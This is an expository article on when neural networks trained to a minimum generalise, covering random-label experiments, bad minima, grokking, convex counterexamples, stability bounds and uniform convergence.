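# Do neural networks trained to a minimum generalise? Theory, evidence and the case of learned controllers

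## What training minimises and what deployment requires

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable constants, called weights. Training sets the weights so that the function reproduces a finite set of examples, such as photographs labelled with the object in each, or records of how a driver turned the wheel in each situation on a road. People then use the network on inputs outside that set. Generalisation means success on those new inputs, and the theory of generalisation is about when success on the examples implies it. This matters for neural networks because they usually have enough weights to reproduce their examples perfectly, whatever those examples are, so a perfect score on them is weak evidence of generalisation.

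### What happens in training

CIFAR-10, for example, is a standard collection of 60,000 colour photographs, each 32 by 32 pixels and with one of ten labels such as "frog" or "truck". Each pixel has three colour values, so an image is a list of 3,072 numbers. A network that classifies these images computes weighted sums of the numbers, passes each sum through a nonlinear function (often one that replaces negative values with zero), and repeats this over several layers to produce ten scores, one per label. The label with the highest score is the network's answer. We write f(x; w) for the output on input x with weights w. Training changes w but not the architecture, which is the layout of the layers.

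A loss function ℓ puts a number on how wrong an output is. The plainest one charges 1 for a wrong label and 0 for a right one, so that its average is the error rate. Training needs something smoother, since a tiny change in the weights usually leaves the count of errors where it was and so gives no hint of which way to go. For classification the usual choice charges more the less probability the network assigns to the right label. With n training examples (x₁, y₁), …, (xₙ, yₙ), the training loss, or empirical risk, is the average

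L(w) = (1/n) Σᵢ ℓ(f(xᵢ; w), yᵢ).

Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) lowers this average in small steps. Each step computes the gradient of the loss on a random batch of examples (the direction in which the loss rises fastest as the weights change) and moves the weights the opposite way. One pass through the whole training set is an epoch, and a run on a small data set may take hundreds of epochs. Practitioners use the term "SGD" loosely. The lecture note *Machine Learning* (2025), for instance, generally uses it to mean Adam and similar methods, which adapt the step size for each weight.

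A minimum is a setting of the weights from which no small change lowers the training loss. It is a global minimum if no other setting gives a lower loss, and otherwise a local one. SGD is not guaranteed in general to find a global minimum, but with large networks it often gets very close. Hardt and Recht's textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) reports that this success is widely believed to depend on having many more weights than training examples. A network is overparameterised if it has more weights than it needs to fit its training set. It interpolates the data if it fits every training example, including any with wrong labels.

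### From the training set to new examples

Deployment requires low loss on inputs that were absent from training. The theory assumes that the training examples and all later ones are independent draws from a fixed probability distribution D. The population risk R(w) is the expected loss on one new draw. Nobody can compute it, because nobody knows D. Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn (2026), in *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor*, describe the assumption of independent draws from a fixed distribution as a substantial one about the uniformity of nature. Everyday data easily violate it. For example, two frames of driving video taken a tenth of a second apart are far from independent.

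Researchers can estimate R(w) by holding back some examples as a test set. If the weights do not depend on those examples, the average loss on them is an ordinary sample average and approaches R(w) as the set grows. *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (Recht, Roelofs and colleagues, 2019) reports that with 10,000 test images, the 95% confidence interval for accuracy extends no more than about one percentage point either side. The training set cannot provide this kind of estimate because the weights were chosen to fit it. A test set can also become unreliable, though more slowly, if researchers keep adjusting their models to score well on it.

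The generalisation gap is the difference R(w) − L(w). A small gap does not by itself mean that a network performs well. A network that guesses at random among ten labels is wrong 90% of the time on both training images and new ones, so its gap is zero.

Underfitting and overfitting are two ways a model can end up with high population risk. Sterkenburg and colleagues use the example of telling good mangoes from bad by colour and softness, with each past purchase plotted as a point in a square. If the good mangoes cluster in the middle, a single straight line underfits because it cannot separate them from the rest, so it misclassifies both past and future mangoes. A boundary that winds around every bad mango on record overfits, classifying all the past mangoes correctly but future ones less accurately than a plain oval would. In the textbook sense, both terms describe a whole model, based on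 its average loss. The usual graph of risk against model complexity is U-shaped, with underfitting on the left arm and overfitting on the right. Hardt and Recht doubt that this graph looks much like what practitioners observe, and many large networks with zero training error do predict well.

### The error in use as a sum of three terms

Population risk concerns new examples from the source that supplied the training set. In use, the inputs often come from somewhere else: another camera, or winter roads after a summer of data collection. Call the new distribution D′ and the expected loss under it R′(w). Then

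R′(w) = L(w) + [R(w) − L(w)] + [R′(w) − R(w)].

The first term is the training loss, the second is the generalisation gap, and the third is the change in risk when the distribution changes. The equation is true by construction, since everything on the right except R′(w) cancels, but it is useful because different things govern the three terms. SGD changes all three, since they all depend on w, but it measures and targets only the training loss. More data from D will usually shrink the second term but need not help with the third. The third can be negative if conditions are easier in use than in training.

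Recht and colleagues built a new CIFAR-10 test set of 2,000 images, drawing on the same larger pool of pictures as the original and following the same labelling instructions. A VGG network, a widely used type of image classifier, labelled 93.0% of the original test images correctly and 84.9% of the new ones. If its training error was zero, as is common for networks of this size, the 15.1% error on the new images consists of a 7.0-point gap between the training set and the original test set and an 8.1-point gap between the two test sets. More than half of the error would then come from a change of distribution that the researchers had worked hard to avoid.

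That reading needs some care because the new test set is small enough to leave an uncertainty of one or two points. Years of tuning against the original test set might also have made the 7.0 too low, in which case part of the 8.1 belongs in the second term. Recht and colleagues found little sign of this. The models they tested kept almost the same ranking on the new images, and later models, which had the most opportunity for such tuning, lost fewer points than earlier ones. They attribute the drop mainly to the new images being slightly harder.

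In a closed loop, a network's outputs affect its later inputs, so D′ depends on the network. A controller that steers slightly too far left next receives a view of the road from too far left. Predictions can also change the data they are meant to predict. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo et al., 2020) gives the example of traffic forecasts that alter the traffic, and the survey *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) writes the distribution after deployment as a function of the model's parameters. In the formula above, D′ becomes D′(w), and the third term depends on both the errors the network makes on given inputs and the inputs it brings about. Retraining on the new data changes w, which changes the distribution again.

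### Networks that fit random labels

Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016) showed in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* that the second term can be almost any size once training has brought the first to zero. They took the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10 and replaced every label with a random one. They then trained standard networks on the true labels and on the random ones, using the same architecture, optimiser and settings. Random labels have no relation to the images, so nothing a network learns from them can help it classify new images, and its expected accuracy on those is about 10%.

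The networks fitted the random labels anyway. The figures below are accuracies in per cent, from runs without the usual precautions against overfitting.

| Network | Weights | True labels, training | True labels, test | Random labels, training | Random labels, test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inception (small version) | 1,649,402 | 100.0 | 85.75 | 100.0 | 9.78 |
| AlexNet (small version) | 1,387,786 | 100.0 | 76.07 | 99.82 | 9.86 |
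| Three hidden layers of 512 units | 1,735,178 | 100.0 | 52.39 | 100.0 | 10.48 |
| One hidden layer of 512 units | 1,209,866 | 100.0 | 50.51 | 99.34 | 10.61 |

The Inception network's generalisation gap is 14 percentage points with true labels and 90 with random labels, with zero training error in both cases. Random labels lengthened training only by a small constant factor. On ImageNet, which has 1.28 million training images and 1,000 classes, a larger Inception network fitted 95.20% of random labels without retuning. Networks also fitted CIFAR-10 labels after the researchers replaced the images with pure noise. When they randomised only a fraction of the labels, the networks still fitted all of them, and test error rose steadily towards 90% as the fraction grew.

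A theorem in the same paper shows that a network with one hidden layer and 2n + d weights can reproduce any n target values on n distinct inputs of d numbers each. The construction projects the inputs onto a line, which puts them in an order, and gives each input a hidden unit whose threshold lies just below it. Each unit outputs zero for every input before its own, so one can solve for the output weights in order. The first input involves only the first unit, and each later input adds one unknown. For CIFAR-10 the total is about 103,000 weights, a sixteenth as many as the Inception network had. The theorem establishes only that suitable weights exist, while the paper's experiments show that SGD finds weights that fit random labels.

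In a later republication, *Understanding Deep Learning (Still) Requires Rethinking Generalization*, Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2021) pointed out that a quantity that is the same in both runs cannot explain why one generalises and the other does not. The number of weights, the architecture and the choice of optimiser therefore cannot explain the difference on their own. Neither can easy optimisation, since both runs were easy to optimise.

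The same reasoning shows that a family of classical guarantees is uninformative for these networks. These guarantees bound the gap by the capacity of the model class, which is roughly the variety of labellings that its functions can reproduce. One measure of capacity, Rademacher complexity, is roughly how well the class can fit random labels, and these networks score near the maximum. A bound that depends only on the class of functions and the number of examples must also hold for randomly labelled data, where the gap is 90 points, so it cannot be below 90 points for the true labels. Uniform stability, which measures how far the loss on any example can shift when one training example changes, fails for a similar reason, because it does not depend on the labels.

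Regularisation does not explain the difference either. Randomly cropping the images and penalising large weights together raised the Inception network's test accuracy from 85.75% to 89.05%, a useful gain, but the network achieved most of that accuracy without them. These methods also did not reliably stop networks from fitting random labels, although AlexNet failed to converge on such labels when trained with the weight penalty.

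The classical theorems are still true, but large networks do not meet their conditions. As Sterkenburg and colleagues point out, those guarantees cover the worst case over all possible distributions, and a network without them may still do well on the distributions people care about. The experiment does not rule out bounds that use the labels or the particular weights that training reached, because these bounds can differ between the two runs. It also does not prove that a network trained on true labels has memorised them, only that it could memorise noise. Any explanation of generalisation has to involve which solution training reaches, because minima that fit the training data equally well can differ widely in test accuracy, even when the final training uses only true labels. *Bad Global Minima Exist and SGD Can Reach Them* (Liu, Papailiopoulos and Achlioptas, 2019) reports one such comparison,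 with test accuracies of 84.8% and 56.0%.

### Training that stops before a minimum

"Trained to a minimum" is a fair description of the networks in the table, but it fits many large language models badly. These models learn to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in a very large body of text, and their developers usually decide in advance how much computation to use. According to *Train Smarter, Not Longer* (2026), most early large language models were trained for a single epoch. Such a run ends when it has used the planned amount of computation, typically while the loss is still falling.

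In single-pass training, each batch is new to the model, so its loss just before the update already estimates population risk. As long as the text contains few duplicates, the generalisation gap stays small and the first two terms more or less merge, but single-pass training does not reduce the third.

Repeating training text is becoming more common because models have grown faster than the supply of human text. Chai and Xiong (2026), in *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?*, measured the effect in language models with up to about 2 billion weights. Tokens in a second epoch were worth 0.87 to 1.02 times as much as fresh ones. Repeated tokens fell to half the value of fresh ones, on average, after roughly four to ten epochs, and this took more epochs in models with more training text per weight. With the amount of distinct text fixed, loss on held-out text was lowest at about 15 epochs for a model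 with 127 million weights and at about 4 for one with 2 billion. Further passes made predictions on new text worse, so a developer who wants the best predictions has reason to stop even though the training loss could still fall.

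## Minima that fit the training data and fail on new data

A network can do badly on new data because it never fitted the training data, or because it fitted the training data with weights that fail on other data. Small networks are prone to the first problem, but large networks usually fit their training data, so the second is the main concern for them.

### Whether training reaches a global minimum

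*SGD Learns Over-parameterized Networks that Provably Generalize on Linearly Separable Data* (Brutzkus, Globerson and colleagues, 2017) gives a simple case in which SGD gets stuck. The training set has d examples, all labelled positive. The i-th example is a list of d numbers with a 1 in position i and zeros elsewhere. The network has one hidden layer of 2k ReLU units, each of which outputs the weighted sum of its inputs if that sum is positive and zero otherwise. Half of the units add to the network's output and the other half subtract from it. Training changes only the weights going into the units.

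A ReLU unit that outputs zero on an example also has a zero gradient there, so that example cannot change its weights. If none of the k adding units responds to an example at the random start, none ever will, because the other examples have zeros in the input position that determines the response to this one. The loss on that example then never reaches zero. Each adding unit has an even chance of missing a given example, so all k miss it with probability 2⁻ᵏ. With 1,000 examples, the theorem gives at least a 99% chance of getting stuck with 14 hidden units, and at least a 99% chance of reaching a global minimum with 36. The wider network succeeds because it is more likely to start with an active adding unit for every example. The 14-unit network does not fail for lack of weights, since it has 14,000 trainable weights and a single unit with suitable weights could fit all the examples.

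Large image classifiers rarely fail to fit their training data. Liu and colleagues trained four standard architectures on four image datasets, and almost every combination reached 100% training accuracy. Only DenseNet fell slightly short on some of the datasets.

Brutzkus and colleagues proved more about "leaky" units, which multiply negative sums by a small constant α instead of replacing them with zero. These units always pass some gradient back. If the data have two classes and are linearly separable, meaning that a flat boundary can divide the classes with some margin, then every point where the gradient of the training loss is zero is a global minimum. Here SGD takes one example at a time and changes the weights only if the network does not yet classify that example correctly by a sufficient margin.

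The convergence proof compares the current weights with those of a known solution. Every update raises the inner product of the two weight vectors by at least a fixed amount, so after t updates it has grown at least in proportion to t. The length of the current weight vector grows no faster than √t. Since an inner product cannot exceed the product of the two vectors' lengths, the updates must stop after some number M. M depends on the margin, α and the step size, but has an upper bound that does not depend on the number of hidden units.

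Generalisation follows from the same count. The final weights depend only on the starting weights and the at most M examples that triggered updates. The remaining examples had no influence on the weights, so they work almost like a test set, and the network classifies all of them correctly. With probability at least 1 − δ, the error rate on new examples is at most (8M/n) ln(n/δ). The logarithm is there because the data determined which examples were left over. If M were 100 and n were 100,000, the error rate would be below about 13% with 99% confidence, however large the network.

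This guarantee applies to SGD, not to global minima in general. A large enough network of this kind can fit any labels, so for any given test set, some of its global minima do badly. In an experiment on 3,000 images of handwritten 3s and 5s, networks with 10, 100 and 1,000 hidden units all reached a global minimum and classified new digits well. The theorem shows that the extra size need not do harm, but it doesn't show that the extra size helps, since a plain linear classifier can also learn linearly separable data.

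### Starting from a bad place

No comparable theorem covers large networks trained on ordinary photographs, and their test accuracy can depend on where SGD starts. The two test accuracies from Liu and colleagues given earlier came from training the same network on the same true labels from different starting weights. The higher figure came from an ordinary random start. For the lower one, they made several copies of each training image, blanked out a random subset of the pixels in each copy, and gave every copy a random label. They trained the network until it fitted these random labels, which took no knowledge of the true ones, and then continued training it on the original images with the true labels.

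The table shows the test accuracy (%) of a ResNet18, a widely used image classifier, on CIFAR-10, averaged over five runs. Data augmentation here means training on randomly cropped and mirrored images. Weight decay is a penalty on large weights, and momentum carries part of each step into the next. Training accuracy was within 0.01 percentage points of 100% in every case.

| Training method | Random start | Bad start |
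|---|---|---|
| Plain SGD | 84.8 | 56.0 |
| Data augmentation | 93.4 | 89.4 |
| Weight decay | 87.4 | 83.2 |
| Momentum | 89.2 | 89.0 |
| Data augmentation and weight decay | 94.7 | 94.2 |
| Data augmentation and momentum | 93.4 | 92.8 |
| Weight decay and momentum | 89.1 | 88.9 |
| All three | 95.3 | 95.3 |

Starting from the bad start point cut plain SGD's test accuracy by almost 29 points. The drop reached 40 points on CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes, and grew with the number of randomly labelled copies. Data augmentation and weight decay together eliminated nearly all of the drop.

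Liu and colleagues also measured how far the weights moved during training, as a multiple of the length of the final weight vector. With plain SGD from a random start, the distance was 0.95 when fitting the true labels and 0.87 when fitting random ones. From the bad start, it was only 0.21 for the true labels. SGD seems to have changed the existing solution just enough to classify every training image correctly. With all three additions, the distance was 12.4 from the bad start and 3.9 from a random start. These last two figures probably overstate the movement, because weight decay shrinks the final weights and the measure divides by their length.

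In a toy version with two clusters of points in a plane, SGD from a random start produced a boundary about midway between the clusters. SGD from the bad start produced a needlessly twisted boundary that passed close to many of the points. The image classifiers trained from the bad start likewise had larger weights and were more likely to misclassify an image after small deliberate changes to it.

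Liu and colleagues conclude that regularisation changes the course of training far from any minimum, by penalising complicated solutions while the network still fits the data poorly. They therefore think it does more than select among solutions that fit equally well. Momentum complicates this explanation because it closed the gap on its own without penalising complexity. At the setting they used, momentum can make the effective step up to ten times as long, and they acknowledge that very large steps might also let SGD escape a bad start. Perhaps anything that moves the weights far enough away would help. The bad start is artificial, and ordinary random starts gave consistently good results, but plain SGD evidently does not reach good minima from every starting point.

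### Generalisation that arrives late

Sometimes a network that fits its training data and fails on new data begins to generalise if training continues. Alethea Power and colleagues at OpenAI described this in 2022 for small algorithmic data sets and called it grokking. A typical task is modular addition, which works like adding hours on a 12-hour clock, where 9 plus 5 is 2. The network trains on some of the possible sums and has to predict the rest. Training accuracy becomes perfect early, while accuracy on the missing sums stays poor for a long time and then rises abruptly.

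Training can still change the network during the long wait because the loss can keep falling after training accuracy is perfect. The usual loss for classification falls as the network becomes more confident in answers that are already right, and weight decay adds a penalty on large weights. One explanation of grokking is that the network first memorises the sums, which is easier than finding the general rule but takes larger weights. Weight decay then slowly favours the rule. The interpretability researcher Neel Nanda has suggested that the network may learn the rule gradually, even though accuracy on new data jumps late. Another explanation is that the weights stay close to their starting values at first and only later move in directions that matter for the task.

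Researchers have also seen grokking in deeper networks and in models that are not neural networks. It is still the exception, because accuracy on new data normally improves alongside training accuracy. In the language models discussed earlier, too many passes over the same text made predictions worse. Longer training can therefore improve poor test accuracy after training accuracy has reached 100%, but it does not do so reliably.

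### Convex problems in which a minimum fails

It is hard to say exactly why one minimum of a large network fails on new data and another does not. One can work out the reasons by hand in stochastic convex optimisation, which is about the simplest setting in which a minimum can fail. Let ℓ(w, z) be the loss of weights w on example z. This loss must be convex in w, meaning that between any two settings of the weights, its graph never rises above the straight line joining the two end values. Every local minimum is therefore global, so training cannot get stuck at a worse one. The theory also assumes that the weights lie in a bounded region, usually a ball of radius 1, that the slope of the loss is bounded, and that examples are drawn independently from a fixed distribution, as before.

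Neural network losses are not convex, so positive results from the convex setting do not automatically apply to them. Counterexamples from that setting are more useful, because a general principle about minima should hold at least in the convex case.

The following example is a slight variant of one by Shalev-Shwartz, Shamir and colleagues (2010), in *Learnability, Stability and Uniform Convergence*. Each example z is a list of d fair coin flips, recorded as 0 or 1, and the loss is

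ℓ(w, z) = Σᵢ zᵢwᵢ².

Each zᵢ equals 1 with probability ½, so the population risk is R(w) = ½ Σᵢ wᵢ², which is zero only at w = 0. The training loss is L(w) = Σᵢ (hᵢ/n) wᵢ², where hᵢ is the number of training examples with a 1 in position i. If hᵢ is zero, wᵢ can take any value without changing the training loss.

With n = 10 examples, a given position is 0 in all of them with probability 1/1,024. With 5,000 positions, the chance that at least one is always 0 is 1 − (1 − 1/1,024)^5,000, or about 99%. Setting the weight to 1 on such a position and 0 on all the others gives zero training loss, so this is a global minimum, but the population risk is 1/2.

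Gradient descent with step size η multiplies each weight by 1 − 2ηhᵢ/n at every step. If all the weights start at zero, they stay there, which is the perfect solution. If training starts from a weight vector of length 1 with 5,000 equal entries, nearly all of them shrink towards zero and about five stay unchanged, for a population risk of about 0.0005. Gradient descent reaches a bad minimum only if the starting weights on unseen positions are large. This loosely resembles what Liu and colleagues found, including the effect of weight decay, which would shrink the weights on unseen positions too.

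This example has both good and bad minima. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues also built a problem whose training loss has no good minimum. They took the square root of the loss above and added a very small term that pulls every weight towards 1. Only this term affects the weight at an unseen position. With infinitely many positions there is always an unseen one, and the only minimiser of the training loss has a population risk of at least 1/2, whereas w = 0 has a risk of at most 0.01.

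These examples need very many weights relative to the number of training examples. With 5,000 positions, going from 10 training examples to 20 cuts the chance that some position is unseen from 99% to about 0.5%. Feldman (2016), in *Generalization of ERM in Stochastic Convex Optimization*, showed that about six weights per training example are enough. His construction uses directions in place of positions. In a space of d dimensions, one can choose at least 2^(d/6) directions with at least 60 degrees between any two. Each example contains a random half of these directions, and its loss is 1/2 unless the weights point closely enough along one of the directions it contains. With at most d/6 examples, it is more likely than not that some direction appears in none of them. Weights of length 1 in that direction have the lowest possible training loss, 1/2, but a population risk of 3/4. A similar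 construction works for smooth losses, though with a smaller difference.

Feldman's problem still has good minimisers, such as w = 0, and he left open whether every minimiser could fail in a problem with so few weights. *All ERMs Can Fail in Stochastic Convex Optimization* (Burla and Livni, 2026) shows that this can happen. Its problem also has six weights per example, but the training loss has only one minimiser. With probability at least one half, that minimiser's population risk exceeds the best possible by an amount that does not shrink as the data grow. The same is true of any weights whose training loss is within about n^(−3/2) of the minimum, up to a constant factor. For n = 10,000 examples, n^(−3/2) is one millionth.

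SGD can still learn this problem from a number of examples that does not depend on the number of weights, and so can training with a penalty on large weights. Both succeed because they minimise the training loss less precisely. With 10,000 examples, a suitable penalty leaves the training loss within roughly 0.01 of its minimum, a much wider margin than 0.000001. Plain gradient descent gets within 0.000001, and also fails, if the step size times the number of steps reaches the order of n^(3/2), where n is the number of examples.

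Some researchers have suggested that large networks generalise because a typical solution that fits the data is a good one, so even a random choice among such solutions would work. Burla and Livni's result means this cannot be the general reason SGD works on convex problems. It does not show how often typical solutions are good in practice, since they designed the problem to be a worst case.

### Stability

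A penalty on large weights helps in these problems because it limits the influence of any single example. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues proved that replacing one of the n examples moves the minimiser of the penalised loss by a distance of order 1/(λn) at most, where λ is the strength of the penalty. Hardt, Recht and Singer applied the same idea to SGD without a penalty in *Train faster, generalize better* (2015).

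A training algorithm is ε-uniformly stable if, for any two training sets that differ in one example, the expected losses of the two models it produces differ by at most ε on every possible input. The expectation is over the algorithm's random choices.

Stability limits the generalisation gap, and the proof is short. Draw a training set S = (z₁, …, zₙ) and one more independent example z′. Let S⁽ⁱ⁾ be the training set S with zᵢ replaced by z′. Since z′ is new to A(S), the expected value of ℓ(A(S), z′) is the expected population risk. The expected training loss is the average over i of the expected value of ℓ(A(S), zᵢ). Now swap the names of zᵢ and z′. Both are independent draws from the same distribution, so this changes no expected value, and ℓ(A(S), zᵢ) has the same expectation as ℓ(A(S⁽ⁱ⁾), z′). Therefore

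E[R(A(S)) − L(A(S))] = (1/n) Σᵢ E[ℓ(A(S), z′) − ℓ(A(S⁽ⁱ⁾), z′)].

Each term on the right compares two models whose training sets differ in one example, on the same input. So each term is at most ε, and the expected gap is too.

It remains to show that SGD is stable. Imagine two runs with the same starting weights and the same random order, on training sets that differ in one example. Suppose that the loss is convex, that its slope is at most G, and that it is smooth, meaning that its gradient changes by at most β per unit of distance. If both runs use a shared example and the step size η is at most 2/β, the step cannot push the two sets of weights further apart. A step on the example that differs can add at most 2ηG to the distance between them, and each step has a 1/n chance of using that example. After T steps the expected distance is at most 2ηGT/n, and since the slope is at most G, the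 losses differ by at most

2G²ηT/n.

With G = 1, 10,000 examples and a step size of 1/√n = 0.01, the expected gap is at most 0.02 after one pass and at most 0.2 after ten. If the loss is also strongly convex, which a penalty on large weights ensures, the bound does not keep growing with more training.

Hardt and colleagues also proved a version for smooth non-convex losses. The proof relies on SGD usually taking many steps before it first uses the example that differs between the two runs. If the step size at step t is proportional to 1/t, the steps are already small by then, so the runs have less opportunity to separate. The number of steps can then grow somewhat faster than n while the gap still goes to zero.

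Networks are usually trained with large steps for much longer than this. Liu and colleagues, for instance, held the step size at 0.1 for the first 150 of 350 epochs on CIFAR-10. The bound also does not depend on the labels, a weakness of uniform stability noted earlier. The theorem gives a reason why short training might help generalisation, but it does not explain the accuracy of networks trained for hundreds of epochs.

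### The second pass over the data

For smooth convex losses, the stability bound grows by the same amount with every pass, so a second pass at most doubles it. Without smoothness, a second pass can do far more damage. Vansover-Hager, Koren and Livni (2025), in *Rapid Overfitting of Multi-Pass Stochastic Gradient Descent in Stochastic Convex Optimization*, studied how far the population risk of SGD can lie above the best possible. After one pass with a step size of about 1/√n, the excess is at most of order 1/√n, which is the best guarantee that any algorithm can give in this setting. From the end of the second pass onwards, the worst case is of order

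1/(ηT) + η√T,

where T is the total number of steps. With the same step size and T = 2n, the second term is about √2 for every n, so more data do not make it smaller. In other words, one further pass can turn an optimal solution into one with a constant excess risk. The problem that shows this has a number of weights proportional to the number of examples.

During the first pass, every example is new when SGD uses it. The current weights cannot depend on it, so each step is on average a step down the population risk. By the end of the pass, the weights can contain a record of the whole training set. If the loss has kinks, this record can strongly affect later steps, because the gradient can jump when the weights change only slightly. In Vansover-Hager and colleagues' construction, the record steers later steps towards a direction that is missing from the training set, like the unseen directions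 in Feldman's problem. Kinks also break the stability argument, because two runs with nearly identical weights can move apart when they take quite different steps on the same example.

Smaller steps reduce the damage. For a given T, the sum above is smallest when η is about T^(−3/4), which makes it of order T^(−1/4). With 10,000 examples and two passes, this is roughly 0.1, compared with 0.01 for a single pass at the usual step size (both up to constant factors). Making n passes with steps n times smaller than usual restores the optimal order. Drawing examples at random with replacement does not avoid the problem, since the same worst case appears after about n log n steps, roughly the number needed to draw every example at least once.

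According to Vansover-Hager and colleagues, the exact worst case for several passes over the training data is still unknown for smooth losses. If the losses are also non-negative, gradient descent and SGD are known to generalise optimally with suitable settings, but Schliserman, Vansover-Hager and Koren (2026) show in *Flat Minima and Generalization* that some flat minima of these losses still fail on new data.

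Networks with ReLU units are not smooth, so theorems that assume smoothness do not strictly cover them. A second pass over the training data can still be useful in practice, and in the language models described earlier it was almost as useful as fresh text. But the theorem shows that a procedure with an optimal guarantee for one pass is not necessarily safe for two.

### Generalising without fitting the training data

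SGD can also do well on new data while fitting its training data badly. Koren, Livni and colleagues (2022), in *Benign Underfitting of Stochastic Gradient Descent*, constructed a convex problem in which one pass over n examples at the standard step size brings the population risk within order 1/√n of the best possible, while the training loss stays above its minimum by a constant, so the generalisation gap is large and negative.

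In this problem each example is again a list of zeros and ones, but ones are rare. The main part of the loss measures the size of the weights in the positions where the example has a 1. There are so many positions that, at every step, some position has had a 1 in every example so far. A second part of the loss makes SGD move the weight in that position away from zero. Later examples almost certainly have a 0 there, so no later step corrects the move. By the end, the loss is high on the examples SGD has already used and almost zero on new ones. The original construction needed a number of weights exponential in n, but Vansover-Hager and colleagues later reduced that number to roughly a multiple of n.

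Koren and colleagues proved that, after one pass at this step size on a convex problem, the expected population risk exceeds the expected training loss by at most order 1/√n, so the opposite error cannot be large. They also found that the effect depends on how SGD picks its examples. If SGD instead makes n random draws from the training set with replacement, and suitably averages the weights along the way, both the excess population risk and the gap between population risk and training loss are at most of order 1/√n.

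To prove that a model generalises, most methods bound its population risk by the training loss plus the generalisation gap. In Koren and colleagues' problem, both terms are large for SGD's solution, so no such method can show that the solution is good, even though it is nearly optimal. The classical proof for SGD bounds the population risk directly, without using the training loss. It relies on each example being new when SGD uses it, so it covers only the first pass over the data.

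## Bounds that can be computed for a trained network

The theorems in the previous section describe the worst case over a class of problems. Someone using a particular network wants a numerical guarantee for that network, such as an error rate below 5% on new examples, with 95% confidence. The easiest way to get one is to test the network on examples that were not used in training.

### The held-out test set

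Suppose the loss always lies between 0 and 1, as it does when it counts errors. Let T be the average loss of a network with fixed weights w on n test examples. The n losses are then independent draws with mean R(w), and Hoeffding's inequality limits how far T can fall below R(w) by luck. Its proof starts from the fact that a random quantity X between 0 and 1 with mean μ satisfies E[exp(s(μ − X))] ≤ exp(s²/8) for every s > 0. Because the test losses are independent, these exponentials multiply. Markov's inequality (a positive quantity exceeds c times its mean with probability at most 1/c) then gives

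P(R(w) − T ≥ t) ≤ exp(ns²/8 − nst).

The right-hand side is smallest at s = 4t, where it equals exp(−2nt²). Setting this equal to δ and solving for t shows that, with probability at least 1 − δ,

R(w) ≤ T + √(ln(1/δ)/(2n)).

With 10,000 test examples and 95% confidence, the square root is 0.0122, so the true error rate is at most about 1.2 percentage points above the measured one, whatever the size of the network. If errors are rare, exact binomial probabilities give a tighter bound. A network that makes no errors on 10,000 test examples has an error rate below about 0.03% with 95% confidence, because at any higher rate the probability of making no errors would be under 5%.

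One test set can also bound the error of several networks, provided they are all fixed before the test. For the bound to hold for k networks at once, ln(1/δ) becomes ln(k/δ). With 1,000 networks, the margin grows from 1.2 to 2.2 percentage points.

A bound computed from training data has to offer something that a held-out test does not. It leaves every example available for training, which matters when examples are scarce. Gastpar, Nachum and colleagues (2023) argue in *Fantastic Generalization Measures are Nowhere to be Found* that a good bound would also predict how learning algorithms behave under many conditions and could help people design better ones, whereas a test result is measured after training and explains little about why the network succeeded.

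### Uniform convergence

Hoeffding's inequality does not apply directly to the training loss, because the weights depend on the training examples. Uniform convergence solves this problem by bounding the gap between training loss and population risk simultaneously for every network that training might have produced, so the bound also holds for the one it did produce.

For a class of N functions fixed in advance, one can apply Hoeffding's inequality to each function with a failure probability of δ/N. The total failure probability is then at most δ, and every function in the class satisfies

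R(w) ≤ L(w) + √((ln N + ln(1/δ))/(2n)).

Computers store weights with finite precision, so every real network belongs to a finite class. With 32 bits per weight, W weights have 2^(32W) possible settings, so ln N is about 22W. For the small Inception network in the random-label experiment, which has 1.6 million weights, the square root is about 19, or 1,900 percentage points. An error rate cannot exceed 100%, so this bound is vacuous. With the same 50,000 training images, the square root is below 100 percentage points only for networks with fewer than about 4,500 weights.

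Using the VC dimension, a more refined way of counting, does not help enough. The VC dimension of a class of functions is the largest number of inputs that the functions can label in every possible way. Dziugaite and Roy (2017) note in *Computing Nonvacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep (Stochastic) Neural Networks* that the VC dimension of neural networks is usually at least the number of weights, and that bounds based on it need at least that many training examples. They trained on 55,000 images from MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. Each image has 784 pixels, so a first layer with 72 hidden units already has 56,448 weights, too many for such a bound.

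Researchers therefore tried smaller classes of networks that SGD tends to find, such as those whose weights stay close to their starting values. Nagarajan and Kolter (2019), in *Uniform convergence may be unable to explain generalization in deep learning*, found that two leading bounds of this type can get worse with more data. They trained five-layer networks on MNIST, one image per step, until the networks classified 99% of the training images with a fixed margin. Test error fell roughly as n^(−0.43), where n is the number of training images, while the bounds grew at least as fast as n^0.68. Ten times as much data would divide the error by 2.7 and multiply the bound by almost 5. The bounds grew because the weights they depend on became larger and moved further from their starting values as n increased. The problem was less severe when SGD used larger batches.

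### A class of good classifiers with a vacuous bound

Nagarajan and Kolter then shrank the class as far as possible, to only the classifiers that the algorithm produces on typical training sets, and found a case in which the bound is still vacuous.

Their example is a linear classifier whose inputs have two parts. The informative part is 2yu, where y is the label, +1 or −1, and u is a fixed vector of length 1/√n. The noise part, x₂, consists of D Gaussian numbers with mean 0 and variance 32/D, independent of each other and of the label. Training starts with all weights at zero and takes one gradient step per example, which produces the weights w₁ = 2nu on the informative part and w₂ = Σᵢ yᵢx₂ᵢ on the noise.

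The classifier is right when its output has the same sign as the label. On a new input, the informative part contributes 4 in the right direction, since 2nu · 2u = 4n‖u‖² = 4. The noise contributes a random amount with mean zero and standard deviation 32√(n/D). If D is 1,000 times n, the standard deviation is about 1, and the classifier is wrong on about 0.004% of new inputs.

On a training input, the noise contributes much more, because w₂ contains that input's own noise. This adds about 32, so the total is about 36 in the right direction. Reversing the sign of the noise in every training example, with everything else unchanged, makes the noise contribute about −32. The total becomes about −28, so the classifier gets every one of these examples wrong.

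Gaussian noise is symmetric, so the reversed data set is exactly as likely as the original. A uniform convergence bound may exclude a fraction δ of data sets as untypical, but the excluded sets must be the same for every classifier. The original and its reversal therefore both remain with probability at least 1 − 2δ. When they do, the classifier trained on the original has a population risk of almost 0 but an average loss of 1 on the reversal. The bound must be at least as large as this difference, so it is close to 1 even though every classifier in the class has a very low population risk.

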